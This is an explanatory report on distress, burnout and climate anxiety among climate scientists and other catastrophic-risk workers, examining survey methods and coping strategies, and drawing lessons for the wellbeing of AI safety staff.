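# The psychological toll of working on catastrophic risks: evidence from climate science, aid work, activism, nuclear weapons and public health, and its lessons for AI safety

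## Why AI safety looks to other professions, and how distress at work is measured

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people in the field study how AI models arrive at their answers, or train them to refuse dangerous requests. Others test models before release, partly through red-teaming, in which a tester plays a malicious user and tries to draw harmful material out of the system. Still others write standards, advise governments or campaign for new laws. Many people in the field believe they are working on a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of mass death, social collapse or human extinction, and some think the worst could come soon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than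 10%.

AI safety is a young field, and researchers have published little about the health of the people in it. Some of those who find the work hard therefore look to older professions that deal with disaster, to learn whether the strain is ordinary, whether it fades, and what eased it for others. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) compares parts of red-teamers' work to four other jobs: actors, who also play villains; therapists, who have to come to terms with their own part in possible harms; conflict photographers, who document horrors; and content moderators, who spend hours reviewing violent and abusive material. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a writer with a long career in climate work, draws lessons for AI safety as a whole, but they concern campaign strategy rather than wellbeing. Applying one profession's experience of distress to another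 depends on both having the same kind of distress and on researchers having measured it in the same way, and often neither is clear.

### Six conditions and one invented worker

Marta is a hypothetical coastal scientist at a government agency. She monitors a coral reef, draws flood maps and interviews survivors after cyclones. This work could cause her six different kinds of distress.

Marta could burn out. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. After three years of short contracts and sixty-hour weeks, Marta is tired on Monday morning, makes sour jokes about maps that nobody reads, and has come to think she is bad at her job. An accountant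 whose work has nothing to do with cyclones could burn out in the same way.

The definition of burnout is disputed. WHO classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. In *Emotional Labor, Burnout, And Animal Advocacy*, the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics uses a wider definition that includes students and unpaid activists, and notes that researchers still disagree about whether burnout is distinct from depression. Studies of activists generally use the wider definition, since WHO's would exclude many of their participants.

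Vicarious trauma is a lasting change in a person's beliefs or symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Marta has never been in a flood, but after forty interviews with people who have, she dreams of floodwater and no longer quite believes that a house is safe to sleep in. Shorter hours might cure her burnout without stopping the dreams. Faunalytics prefers the term "vicarious trauma" for advocates who watch footage of animal abuse, because they witness violence without being its victims.

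Moral distress is the strain of knowing what is right and being prevented from doing it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton described it in 1984 as a product of institutional constraints, and *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024), by psychologists at the University of Bath, uses his definition. For example, Marta knows that her new flood map should be released before the storm season, but the ministry is holding it until after an election.

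If Marta gives in and signs a softened version, and people die on a street that the map showed as dry, she may suffer moral injury, which is lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. This wording comes from the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues, as quoted by Pendse and colleagues. If the minister altered the map behind her back, her loss of trust in the people above her could also count, since the Bath review includes lost confidence in other people's capacity to act ethically. Unlike moral distress, which can end when the obstacle is removed, moral injury follows an event that has already happened.

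The harm may not even have to happen to a real person. Pendse and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues, in which volunteers gave electric shocks of rising voltage to a virtual woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. The volunteers knew she was not real but still showed bodily signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. Red-teamers, whose work involves getting a program to produce cruel responses, have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. It is debatable whether their distress should have the same name as the distress soldiers feel after war.

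The last two conditions come from climate research. Climate anxiety is persistent fear or worry about climate change, and it is not a clinical diagnosis (Medical Xpress, 2023). Ecological grief is grief over species, landscapes and ways of life that have gone or that a person expects to lose. Marta feels climate anxiety when she lies awake over the sea level her daughter will live with in 2070, and ecological grief when she mourns the reef she has dived on since she was a student, most of which is now white and dead. The two are hard to tell apart when a loss is certain but has not happened yet. Many authors therefore use the umbrella term eco-distress, but its definition is broad enough to include a very wide range of feelings, according to the Bath review.

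All six could happen to Marta in the same year. If her agency asked only "Has your job harmed your mental health?", she would answer yes for any of them, and the agency would not know whether she needed fewer hours, a therapist or permission to publish.

### Questionnaires and diagnoses

The usual instrument for burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The original version has 22 statements about work, and respondents mark how often each applies to them, from never to every day. The answers produce separate scores on three scales:

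- emotional exhaustion, the feeling of having nothing left to give;
- depersonalisation, a cold or detached attitude to the people one serves, which becomes "cynicism" in the version for general occupations;
- personal accomplishment, where a low score is the bad sign.

Keeping the scores apart is sensible, because a person can be worn out and still believe in the work. Marta in her first year might have scored high on exhaustion, low on cynicism and high on accomplishment. To report a single burnout percentage, researchers have to choose a cut-off, and because burnout is not a medical diagnosis, there are no confirmed cases to check it against. Suppose 40 of 100 employees score high on exhaustion, and 15 of those 40 also score badly on the other two scales. From the same answers, a team that counts exhaustion alone will report 40% burnout, while a team that requires bad scores on all three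 scales will report 15%.

Many studies measure anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire named after generalised anxiety disorder. Its items include feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying and having trouble relaxing. Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 21. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 conventionally mark mild, moderate and severe anxiety, and 10 is the common threshold for a probable case.

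The word "probable" matters because the GAD-7 screens for anxiety disorders but does not diagnose them. It is a short self-report questionnaire that flags people who may have a disorder so that a clinician can look further. When a disorder is uncommon, the share of people flagged can be much larger than the share who have it. If 50 of 1,000 workers have an anxiety disorder, and a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, it will flag 45 workers with a disorder and 190 without one. A survey would then report that 23.5% of the workforce "screened positive", when the true rate is 5%.

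A clinical interview takes longer than the seven-question GAD-7 but covers things the questionnaire cannot. The clinician asks how long the worry has lasted, whether a drug or physical illness could explain it, and whether another condition fits better. The American psychiatric manual requires at least six months of worry for a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder, whereas the GAD-7 covers only the past two weeks. The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly advises doctors to rule out adjustment, anxiety and mood disorders before concluding that someone has burnout. Interviews cost far more than online forms, so most of what we know about distress in large workforces comes from questionnaires.

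Measures of the newer concepts are even less well established. Psychologists have built scales for moral injury, secondary trauma and climate anxiety, but different teams use different ones. Researchers have mostly studied ecological grief through long interviews, which describe the experience well but are a poor way to estimate how many people have it.

### Who answers, who is missing, and compared with whom

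Even a perfect questionnaire can give a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from those who do not. This error is called response bias, and it can push the result in either direction. Suppose 200 of an organisation's 1,000 staff, or 20%, are burned out. If the survey's title mentions burnout, half of the burned-out staff might reply, but only a quarter of the rest. That would give 100 replies from burned-out staff and 200 from the others, for a reported rate of 33%. If the burned-out staff are instead too tired to open another email and only a tenth of them reply, there would be 20 replies against 200, for a rate of 9%. The researcher could not tell from the replies alone whether the reported rate was too high or too low.

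Surveys of people who work on catastrophic risks are often small and open to anyone who volunteers, which makes this worse. In a July 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Spencer Greenberg discussed a survey his team had run of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. The number of respondents ranged from about 60 to 110 depending on the question, partly because some people gave up halfway through.

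A high rate of distress is also hard to interpret without a suitable comparison group. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. Many moderators are not formal employees of the companies they serve and may lack benefits that would pay for mental healthcare, so the percentage alone cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of working conditions. To attribute the distress to the images, a researcher would want to compare moderators with people who have the same contracts, hours and pay but review something dull. The general population is a poor substitute in most of these cases. If 30% of climate scientists scored above the threshold on the GAD-7 and 10% of all adults did, the cause might be the subject of the research, or it might be short contracts and competition for grants. Comparing the climate scientists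 with geologists of the same age at the same universities would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Nearly every workplace survey samples only people who are still in the job, and the people hurt most by the work are the most likely to have left. Suppose 1,000 people enter a field, 300 of them burn out, and 200 of those 300 quit. A survey of the remaining 800 will find 100 burned-out people, a rate of 12.5%, although 30% of entrants burned out. If attrition (the rate at which people leave) rises, the survey results may even improve. Faunalytics suggests that activists may drop out because of the same emotional commitment that made them join, in which case those who stay are not representative of those who started.

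Sick leave can have the same effect on a smaller scale. By September 2026, several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, were off work with stress, according to a Financial Times report cited by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. A staff survey that month could easily have missed them. Studies can avoid this problem by enrolling people when they start the job and keeping in touch after they leave, but this takes years and money.

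### Feeling bad and functioning badly

Someone can be very distressed and still do good work, sleep and see friends. Distress becomes functional impairment when it disrupts sleep, work, study or relationships. Medical Xpress describes consequences of climate anxiety ranging from trouble sleeping to difficulty working and socialising. Asking people only "Are you worried?" does not distinguish distress from impairment. The GAD-7 form includes an extra question on how difficult the symptoms have made work, home life and getting along with other people, but the answer does not count towards the score.

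The distinction matters more for these professions than for most, because their worry may be correct. Cognitive behavioural theory, the basis of a common talking therapy, traces much distress to beliefs that are far worse than the likely outcome. The Bath review argues that climate scientists' distress is instead a rational response to a real threat, and not an illness. This seems right. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires that the worry be excessive, and a clinician can hardly judge that in a climate scientist, or in someone who puts human extinction at 10%, without taking a view on the climate or on AI. But an accurate belief can still keep a person awake. Marta may be entirely right about the sea level in 2070 and still be unable to finish a report because she worries about it. A clinician can assess whether she is impaired without deciding whether she is right.

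Estimates of impairment depend heavily on who reports it and how. The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which almost half said that climate distress affected their ability to sleep and work. The respondents judged cause and effect for themselves, and the figure does not distinguish occasional poor sleep from losing a job. A low distress score can also mislead. The Faunalytics essay is a first-person account by a fur farm investigator who struggled for years and then for some time stopped feeling anything about the animals, which was worse. An anxiety questionnaire would probably have recorded that numbness as a recovery.

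People can also be impaired without having a disorder. In the survey that 80,000 Hours discussed, very few respondents appeared to have an anxiety or depressive disorder, yet 52% said the psychological challenges of the work hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. A study that counted only probable cases of disorder would have classified most of those people as healthy.

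## How distressed climate scientists are, and how far it impairs them

Climate scientists often report that their subject distresses them, but much less often that the distress keeps them awake, slows their work or spoils their time with family. The fullest evidence comes from *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers in Chile answered questions about both their distress and its effects on their lives.

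### Frequent distress and milder effects in Chile

Sapiains and colleagues emailed invitations to Chilean research centres, universities and public bodies such as the environment ministry. Of the 382 people who started the online survey, 319 answered the questions about climate anxiety. The team removed 70 who did no research on climate change, such as journalists, which left 249. Of these, 45% were 35 or younger and 62% had no children. The team does not report how many people received the invitation, so the response rate is unknown.

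The team defined climate change anxiety as emotional distress in response to the expected impacts of climate change, and asked people how often they felt it. Some 10% answered "every day" and 37% "frequently", so about 47% felt it often. Another 37% answered "sometimes", and 16% "rarely" or "never". Including those who answered "sometimes" raises the share with anxiety from 47% to 83%. In their discussion, Sapiains and colleagues put the figure at 73.1%, which is close to the total for "sometimes" and "frequently" and seems to leave out the people who felt distress daily.

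The same researchers then completed a version of the climate change anxiety scale that the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020. Respondents rate statements, mostly about how the worry affects them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The mean was 1.94, close to 2 ("almost never"). The table gives the answers, in per cent, to nine of the twelve statements about effects.

| Effect of thinking or worrying about climate change | Never | Almost never | Sometimes | Almost always or always |
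|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to concentrate | 35.3 | 34.9 | 25.7 | 4.0 |
| Wanting to cry | 39.8 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| Hard to sleep | 50.2 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| Nightmares | 65.5 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Unable to manage emotions | 39.8 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Hard to have fun with family or friends | 27.3 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 4.8 |
| Hard to balance with the needs of the family | 30.1 | 34.1 | 29.7 | 6.0 |
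| Gets in the way of work or study | 34.9 | 34.5 | 26.9 | 3.6 |
| Friends say they think about it too much | 33.3 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 18.1 |

The two results are compatible. Marta, the hypothetical coastal scientist, might feel distressed whenever she opens her flood model, and so answer "frequently" to the opening question. If she then closes the model, eats dinner and sleeps well, she would answer "never" to most of the statements in the table. People who felt distress more often did tend to report more effects (a correlation of 0.66), but for most of them the effects were still rare.

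A minority fared worse. About 30% said that climate worries got in the way of their work or study at least sometimes, including 3.6%, or nine people, for whom this was almost always or always the case. Roughly one researcher in ten almost always or always felt unable to manage their emotions about climate change. At that rate, a research centre with 30 staff would have three such people, which should concern its director even if the average is reassuring.

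One of the statements, that friends say the respondent thinks about climate change too much, is a poor test of impairment in climate researchers because thinking about climate change is their job. Agreeing with it may signal a problem in people with other jobs. This was also the effect that respondents reported most often.

The team used the GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire described in the previous section, only to test whether climate anxiety and general anxiety go together, and found a moderate correlation of 0.47. The climate scale may therefore partly measure a general tendency to worry. Sapiains and colleagues do not report how many respondents scored above the GAD-7's threshold, so the survey gives no estimate of how many Chilean climate researchers have a probable anxiety disorder.

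### Why the Chilean survey cannot show that experience protects

Mean scores on the climate anxiety scale differed between groups:

- women scored 2.05 and men 1.77;
- researchers without children scored 2.08 and parents 1.72;
- social scientists scored 2.07 and natural scientists 1.85;
- people with less than two years in the field scored 1.98, and people with more than ten years scored 1.70.

Older researchers also scored lower than younger ones, with a correlation of −0.36 between age and score. The largest gap in the list is 0.36 of a point, between parents and people without children. That is more than half a standard deviation, but both groups averaged close to "almost never".

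Parents' lower scores surprised the team, who had predicted that people with children would be more anxious. They suggest that climate change may be one reason some researchers have no children, and that parents have a motive to be optimistic. Age could explain much of the gap more simply, since parents are usually older and older researchers scored lower. The team tested each characteristic separately, without holding the others constant, so parents would score lower as a group even if parenthood itself made no difference.

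Sapiains and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between disciplines. Natural scientists learn early in their training about mass extinctions and other huge upheavals in the Earth's past, which may make the present one less shocking. Alternatively, social scientists may find it more acceptable to admit to strong feelings, and the same could be true of women and younger people. In that case the survey would have found a difference in candour rather than distress. The disciplines differed clearly only on the statements about thoughts and feelings. On those about family, friends and work, the gap was too small to rule out chance.

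The last comparison in the list cannot show whether researchers learn to live with their subject, as Sapiains and colleagues acknowledge, because the veterans and newcomers in a one-off survey are different people from different generations. Someone who joined the field in 2010 may always have been calmer than someone who joined in 2023, and the survey would then find less anxiety among the veterans even if neither person's score had changed during their career.

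The most distressed people may also have left before their tenth year. *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector* (Steentjes and Roberts, 2024) cites a study of British universities in which two-thirds of the participating climate academics were thinking of leaving the field because they felt unsupported. The Chilean gap appeared only in thoughts and feelings, whether or not experience explains it. The team found no difference in functional impairment between people with long and short careers.

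### The IPCC, Swiss and Lithuanian surveys

The most widely cited figure on climate scientists' distress comes from a survey by the journal Nature. In September 2021 Nature emailed the 233 living authors and review editors of the physical science volume of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Ninety-two replied. According to the polling company YouGov, which later asked the American public some of the same questions, 61% of them said they had experienced anxiety, grief or other distress because of concerns over climate change. Only 21% said they experienced such feelings frequently.

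The 61% who reported distress were about 56 people, and 141 of the 233 people invited did not reply. If none of those 141 had felt any distress, the rate for the whole group would be 24%; if all of them had, it would be 85%. For frequent distress, the range is 8% to 69%. The true limits are slightly wider because some respondents skipped questions. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone is not enough to establish that most IPCC authors are distressed.

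In a smaller survey for Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science*, 72% of 80 researchers said that their work or the changing climate affected them emotionally, 41% occasionally and 31% several times a week. When asked how they felt about the future of the climate, about a third chose "alarmed but determined", another third "cautiously optimistic", and 27% were either deeply pessimistic or disengaged and emotionally fatigued. The article does not say how many researchers Swissinfo contacted.

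The share of climate researchers with frequent distress is 47% in Chile, 31% in Switzerland and 21% among the IPCC respondents. These figures should not be used to rank the groups, because the survey questions differed. Nature asked about anxiety, grief or distress, while Swissinfo asked about any emotional effect, which could include anger at a government or sadness about a glacier. The answer "several times a week" is also more definite than "frequently".

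In all three surveys, some climate scientists did not report distress. This was true of 39% of the IPCC respondents, while 6% of the Swiss had no particular emotional response and 5% of the Chileans never felt climate distress. Lise Van Susteren, a psychiatrist in Washington, says in Science News' *How scientists wrestle with grief over climate change* that she does not know a single climate scientist who isn't distressed, but she campaigns on climate and mental health and so probably meets an unusual selection of them.

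A survey of 215 climate experts in Lithuania addressed a different question. Jovarauskaite and Böhm (2021), in *The emotional engagement of climate experts*, wanted to know which emotions experts feel and how these relate to their beliefs about climate change. They sorted the emotions into four groups:

- moral feelings about other people, such as indignation and contempt;
- moral feelings about oneself, such as guilt and shame;
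- feelings about harm already done, such as regret and sympathy;
- feelings about harm to come, such as worry and fear.

Only the last group resembles anxiety. An expert who despises her government and feels ashamed of her own flights could be quite unhappy and still score low on an anxiety questionnaire. The survey can therefore help researchers decide what to ask climate scientists, but it doesn't measure how many are distressed or impaired. Its "experts" also included social scientists and humanities academics, so it covers a broader group than the IPCC survey.

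### A survey about warming, often cited as one about feelings

In 2024 the Guardian surveyed 380 IPCC lead authors and review editors, mainly about how much warming they expected. Only 6% thought the world could still keep to the 1.5 °C limit in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This figure is a forecast and doesn't measure distress, since a person can expect two or three degrees of warming and still feel calm. However, a Nature careers article, which the Environmental Change Institute reproduces in part, presents the 6% as a "stark" result about climate scientists' well-being.

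Most respondents to the Guardian's survey also said they felt distress and frustration at the world's handling of the crisis, and the newspaper's headline described them as terrified but determined to keep fighting. But the survey did not include a screening questionnaire or a measure of impairment, so it is much better evidence of what leading climate scientists expect than of their mental health.

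### Burnout among climate professionals in the United States

Evidence from the United States mostly covers a wider group that includes charity staff, planners and advisers, and it is about burnout more than climate anxiety. In spring 2019 the Adaptive Mind, a project led by the social scientist Susanne Moser at Antioch University, began surveying scientists and others who help society adapt to climate change. According to preliminary results in Science News, 80% of 122 respondents felt burned out, and many said they were not doing enough or not working fast enough. Science News adds that the burnout could have causes beyond climate grief. Heavy workloads and insecure funding would be obvious candidates.

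The 2023 Climate Burnout Report used a better questionnaire, a short version of the standard Burnout Assessment Tool. Steentjes and Roberts write that it found "very high levels of overall burnout" among American climate and environmental professionals, but they don't give a percentage or the number of respondents. Those who had burned out said a primary reason was that they couldn't solve the climate crisis, and they described themselves as lonely and isolated.

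Both results are alarming, but neither shows that climate work burns people out more than other work does. Showing that would require asking the same questions of people in similar jobs in other fields, such as housing charities or transport planning.

### Measured and reported impairment

Nearly all of this evidence depends on people's own judgement of how distress affects them. *Climate anxiety impairs sustained attention* (2025), by Denkova and colleagues at the University of Miami and the University of Kentucky, is a rare exception because it measured how well people kept their minds on a task over time instead of asking them how well they concentrated. The editorial *Climate change anxiety* (2026), which introduces a collection that includes this study, reports that people with higher climate anxiety performed worse, even after the researchers controlled for general anxiety and depression.

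If this holds for climate scientists, it matters because they need to control their attention to check code or read a long dataset. Controlling for general anxiety also partly addresses the concern that the Chilean scale overlapped with the GAD-7. But the study found an association, which doesn't justify the word "impairs" in its title. Climate anxiety may disrupt attention, but people who struggle to control their attention may also find it harder to stop thinking about the climate. The study also looked at climate anxiety in general, not at climate research as an occupation.

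Impairment can be serious in individual cases. Ashlee Cunsolo, a Canadian social scientist, studied how Inuit communities were coping with the loss of sea ice. She told Science News that the stress gave her a pinched nerve in her shoulder and that she took six weeks off work. Erika Berenguer, an Oxford researcher who studies how fire affects the Amazon rainforest, returned from fieldwork in November 2023 with itchy blisters and later needed treatment for gastroparesis, a disorder of the stomach muscles that causes nausea and vomiting. The Environmental Change Institute attributes her symptoms to stress. A physical cause is hard to rule out in a single case, and two cases cannot show how common such breakdowns are. But a survey with a mean of 1.94 could easily include people this badly affected.

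### How little research there is

The University of Bath's *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* was a first attempt to bring this literature together. Scoping reviews map what exists on a subject, usually without grading the quality of the studies, and this one did not grade them. The psychologists searched five databases with terms that included depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They narrowed 2,676 references to about 20 publications (the text indicates 18, but the table lists 21). By comparison, *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025), an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, describes an analysis of 94 studies of climate anxiety in general.

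Even the count of 18 publications overstates the evidence. Only seven contained original data, and several were not about scientists' feelings. One analysed 1,907 comments by Daily Mail readers, and another reviewed studies of public trust. Only seven publications discussed scientists' emotional responses to climate change, and none of those reported on specific mental health problems. The review therefore provides no evidence that climate scientists have high rates of depression or anxiety disorders, or that their rates are normal. Nobody in this literature seems to have interviewed a representative group of climate scientists and made diagnoses.

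The qualitative studies are small. One team interviewed 13 climate scientists and another 16. The second team held its interviews during the Australian bushfires of 2019. Its interviewees expressed sadness and rage, and the Bath psychologists note that the fires may have influenced their answers. Every study took place in a rich Western country, so the later Chilean survey also fills a geographical gap.

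Three publications draw on "Is This How You Feel?", a project that collected letters from climate scientists about their feelings. In 43 letters, Susan Clayton counted 13 mentions of frustration, 11 of concern, 11 of hopefulness and 9 of sadness. Another team examined responses from 44 scientists and found frustration in 16, but noted hope 21 times. The two sets of letters probably overlap heavily, yet the second count of hope is almost twice the first. Whether a sentence like "we still have time" expresses hope is a matter of judgement, so these counts are weak evidence.

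The letters are still interesting because some scientists wrote twice, which makes them almost the only evidence on how the same people change over time. In a third analysis, Joe Duggan and colleagues found that second-time writers referred to fear and anger more often. If experience calmed people, one would expect the opposite. Mentions of hope or optimism also rose, from 48 to 71. The second letters may have been longer or franker, or the scientists who agreed to write again may have been those with the strongest feelings. Climate change also got worse between the letters. Because the project asked people to write about their emotions, the letters cannot show how often climate scientists feel afraid on an ordinary working day.

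### Does knowing more cause more distress?

In a study by Sapiains and colleagues, climate researchers' mean score on the climate anxiety scale was well below the midpoint. The team had expected them to score above it because of their constant exposure to bad news. Many writers on this subject make a similar assumption, that climate scientists suffer more than other people because they know more.

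The best evidence for the claim is the comparison with the American public. In March 2022 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults whether concerns over climate change had caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Thirty-five per cent said yes, against 61% of the IPCC respondents. But if every IPCC author who did not reply would have said no, the rate for all 233 would be 24%, below the American figure. The comparison therefore depends on the authors who did not reply being at least somewhat like those who did.

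Another problem is that the two groups differ in what they believe as well as in how much they know. Among the IPCC respondents, 88% called global warming a crisis and 66% expected catastrophic effects in their lifetime. The American figures were 61% and 25%. People who do not think there is a crisis have little reason to be distressed by it, whatever their expertise. If all the distress in both surveys came from people who saw a crisis, then 69% of the scientists who saw one were distressed, against 57% of the Americans who did, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 12. This rough calculation suggests that a good part of the difference comes from whether people are worried about climate change, and less of it from expertise.

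The scientists also did not report much more disruption to their lives than Americans did. Seventeen per cent of the scientists said that global warming had made them reconsider whether to have children, compared with 18% of Americans, and 41% said it had made them reconsider where to live, compared with 32%. Some of the IPCC authors were probably past the age at which people decide whether to have children, which may have lowered the first figure.

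In Chile, people with more than ten years in the field were less anxious than people with less than two, and natural scientists, who presumably know the physical projections best, were less anxious than social scientists. If knowledge were the main cause of distress, one would expect the opposite. For the reasons given above, though, these differences do not show that knowledge protects people.

In the ten-country survey mentioned in the previous section, almost half of respondents aged 16 to 25 said that climate distress affected their ability to sleep and work. Among the Chilean researchers, 20% had trouble sleeping at least sometimes, and about 30% said that their work or study suffered. The questions were worded differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the young people reported at least as much impairment, and few of them can have been experts. Age seems to matter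 in both groups, and surveys of adults in several countries have also found more climate anxiety among younger respondents.

Two other explanations fit the scientists' own accounts better. One is that it hurts to watch a loved place disappear. The marine biologist Tim Gordon had covered his childhood bedroom in posters of coral reefs, and he must have known about bleaching before he reached the Great Barrier Reef in 2016. He told Science News that he was still unprepared for the silent, colourless rubble he found there. The glaciologist Ethan Welty was overcome with grief when he kayaked across an Alaskan bay that ice had covered ten years earlier, even though he knew the glacier's retreat was partly natural. A modeller who works with the same facts on a screen may never have this experience.

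The other explanation is frustration that nobody acts on what scientists know. In the Swissinfo article, researchers repeatedly complain about governments rather than about the physics. The climate scientist Sonia Seneviratne, of ETH Zurich, feels discouraged and sad when she considers what politicians have done. She surely knows more about climate extremes than she did 20 years ago, but she says she was more pessimistic then because there were no solutions, and today there are.

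## How climate scientists cope with distress and political attack

Most of the evidence on how climate scientists cope comes from interviews and letters, which can describe what people do but rarely show whether it helps. In *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, Head and Harada (2017) studied emotional labour, or managing one's feelings because a job demands it, in a sample of Australian climate scientists. The scientists emphasised dispassion, suppressed painful feelings, joked and switched off from work. They did so partly to protect themselves and their families, but also because scientists are expected to be detached and because climate deniers were influential in Australia.

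For *Making sense of climate change*, Renouf (2021) interviewed 16 climate scientists and other experts in 12 countries, including Fiji, Botswana and Pakistan. The interviews ran from February to May 2019, before the worst of that year's Australian bushfires, so the fires probably influenced the answers less than the Bath review suggests. All 16 had worked on climate change for at least ten years, which makes the study less useful as a source of advice, because people who left the field may have used the same coping methods without success.

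### Distance, jokes, acceptance and action

Many climate scientists compartmentalise, keeping their professional and private selves apart. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* quotes one of Head and Harada's interviewees, who doubted they would be in good shape if they thought about climate change all the time. Marta, the hypothetical coastal scientist, might spend an afternoon mapping floods in her own district and then refuse to think about them over dinner.

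A scientist's way of coping may harm her family. One of Renouf's interviewees admitted that he was more honest about climate change with his students than with his own adult children. Suppressing feelings may also be tiring. The Bath psychologists cite a theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so constant suppression could lead to burnout. That theory is disputed, and large attempts to replicate its main laboratory effect have found little or no effect. Head and Harada found that suppression helped scientists persevere, but concluded that painful emotions need to be acknowledged and discussed. Both could be true if suppression helps in the short term but does harm over many years, but neither interview study followed people over time.

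Other scientists stop taking the subject personally. An expert with 30 years in the field told Renouf that he no longer personalised climate change as much as other people do. Another interviewee was amazed at how much she knew and could put aside. One of Head and Harada's scientists compared this to the way most people treat their own death, which they know about but don't dwell on every day. This distance may be healthy if the person can still face the subject when necessary. A climate scientist in Renouf's study saw a danger that you start to push the subject away and stop thinking about it. From the outside, this could look much like the numbness of the fur farm investigator described earlier, who considered numbness worse than distress.

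Climate scientists use dark humour mainly in response to attacks. Head and Harada's interviewees called the criticism from politicians, the media and deniers "relentless", and regarded dark humour as essential. Jokes let colleagues acknowledge a threat without talking about their feelings. But the same culture can make it hard to admit to being hurt. One interviewee said that anyone who gets down about "that sort of thing" is no longer a climate scientist, and a junior researcher who hears this will probably laugh along even if the abuse bothers her.

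There is less evidence that acceptance helps. One academic among Renouf's 16 interviewees said that "we have lost" and that she had stopped resisting, which she called submission and which eased some of her tension. The Bath psychologists compare this to radical acceptance, which means acknowledging reality without fighting it, and which they link to lower distress. Resignation usually goes with hopelessness and more distress, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a single interview. Her relief would also have a serious downside if it led her to give up work that could still limit the damage.

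Several of the 16 coped, at least partly, by taking action. A Canadian went back to university to study science communication, and an American academic supported a volunteer fire service near his home. But taking action can also expose people to more criticism. In the Nature survey of IPCC authors, 81% thought climate scientists should engage in advocacy, but only 66% did so. Some scientists in other studies feared that activism would damage their credibility.

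It is also unclear how much action relieves distress. Neal Haddaway and Joe Duggan, who study climate scientists' emotions, write in The Conversation that individual and collective climate action can relieve negative feelings. But Duggan had earlier warned, in *Climate anxiety is real*, against assuming that anxiety will go away if we act. A scientist who campaigns for a law and sees it fail may well feel worse.

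### Hope with reasons and hope without them

Duggan also ran "Is This How You Feel?", the letters project mentioned earlier. *Climate emotions* (Duggan, Haddaway and Badullovich, 2021) analysed 73 of the letters, 50 of them first letters and 23 follow-ups written about five years later. "Hope" was the most common positive word, but the team came to think it covered two different attitudes.

Logical hope rests on progress that the writer can point to. Marta's hope would be logical if it came from her ministry releasing last year's flood map on time. Wishful hope is a desire for change without an account of how it might happen, usually alongside bleak statements about the present. Marta would be expressing wishful hope if she wrote that nobody has listened for a decade but she hopes they will before the reef dies.

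According to the Bath review, logical hope was less common among people who wrote a second time. Letters by Katrin Meissner, who directs a climate research centre in Sydney, suggest how this might happen. Inside Story reports that her first letter expressed frustration and fear at people's failure to accept the facts. In her second, on the *ITHYF5* page of Is This How You Feel?, she wrote that the public had become more aware and that the Paris Agreement was a success, but that current targets would still not keep warming within its limits. Another scientist, writing in ConservationBytes' *How I feel now about climate change* (2020), was still angry after five years, but the fury had become "existential malaise".

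The previous section cited the Bath review's figures showing that mentions of hope rose from 48 to 71. That rise is hard to believe, because 71 mentions in the 23 second-round letters would be about three per letter, up from roughly one in the first round. Perhaps 71 is the total for both rounds. The second letters would then have added 23 mentions, or one each, and hope would have barely changed. The reported decline in logical hope is also weak evidence, because it comes from a small group who chose to write again.

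The distinction between logical and wishful hope is still useful. Logical hope gives people something to work on, while wishful hope offers little guidance on what to do next. But people may lose logical hope when progress stalls, and bad news can refute it more easily. Some people manage without either kind. Only three of Renouf's 16 interviewees brought up hope before he asked about it.

### Two days of group therapy

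In *‘Safe Spaces’ and Community Building for Climate Scientists*, Haddaway and Duggan (2023) examined a free group therapy session for environmental scientists living in the United States. Documentary film-makers from Sweden invited 92 people and chose seven of the 15 who agreed, partly for diversity. Haddaway and Duggan had no part in the event, but the film-makers offered them the transcripts.

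The seven, who had never met, spent 18 and 19 February 2022 at a residential venue in New Jersey with a licensed clinical social worker who was also a certified group psychotherapist. They talked for almost 13 hours. Much of the discussion was unguided, but participants also did exercises in which they pictured a favourite place, drew their greatest fear and practised speaking to a child from the future. Other sessions were about relationships, professional duties and whether to have children.

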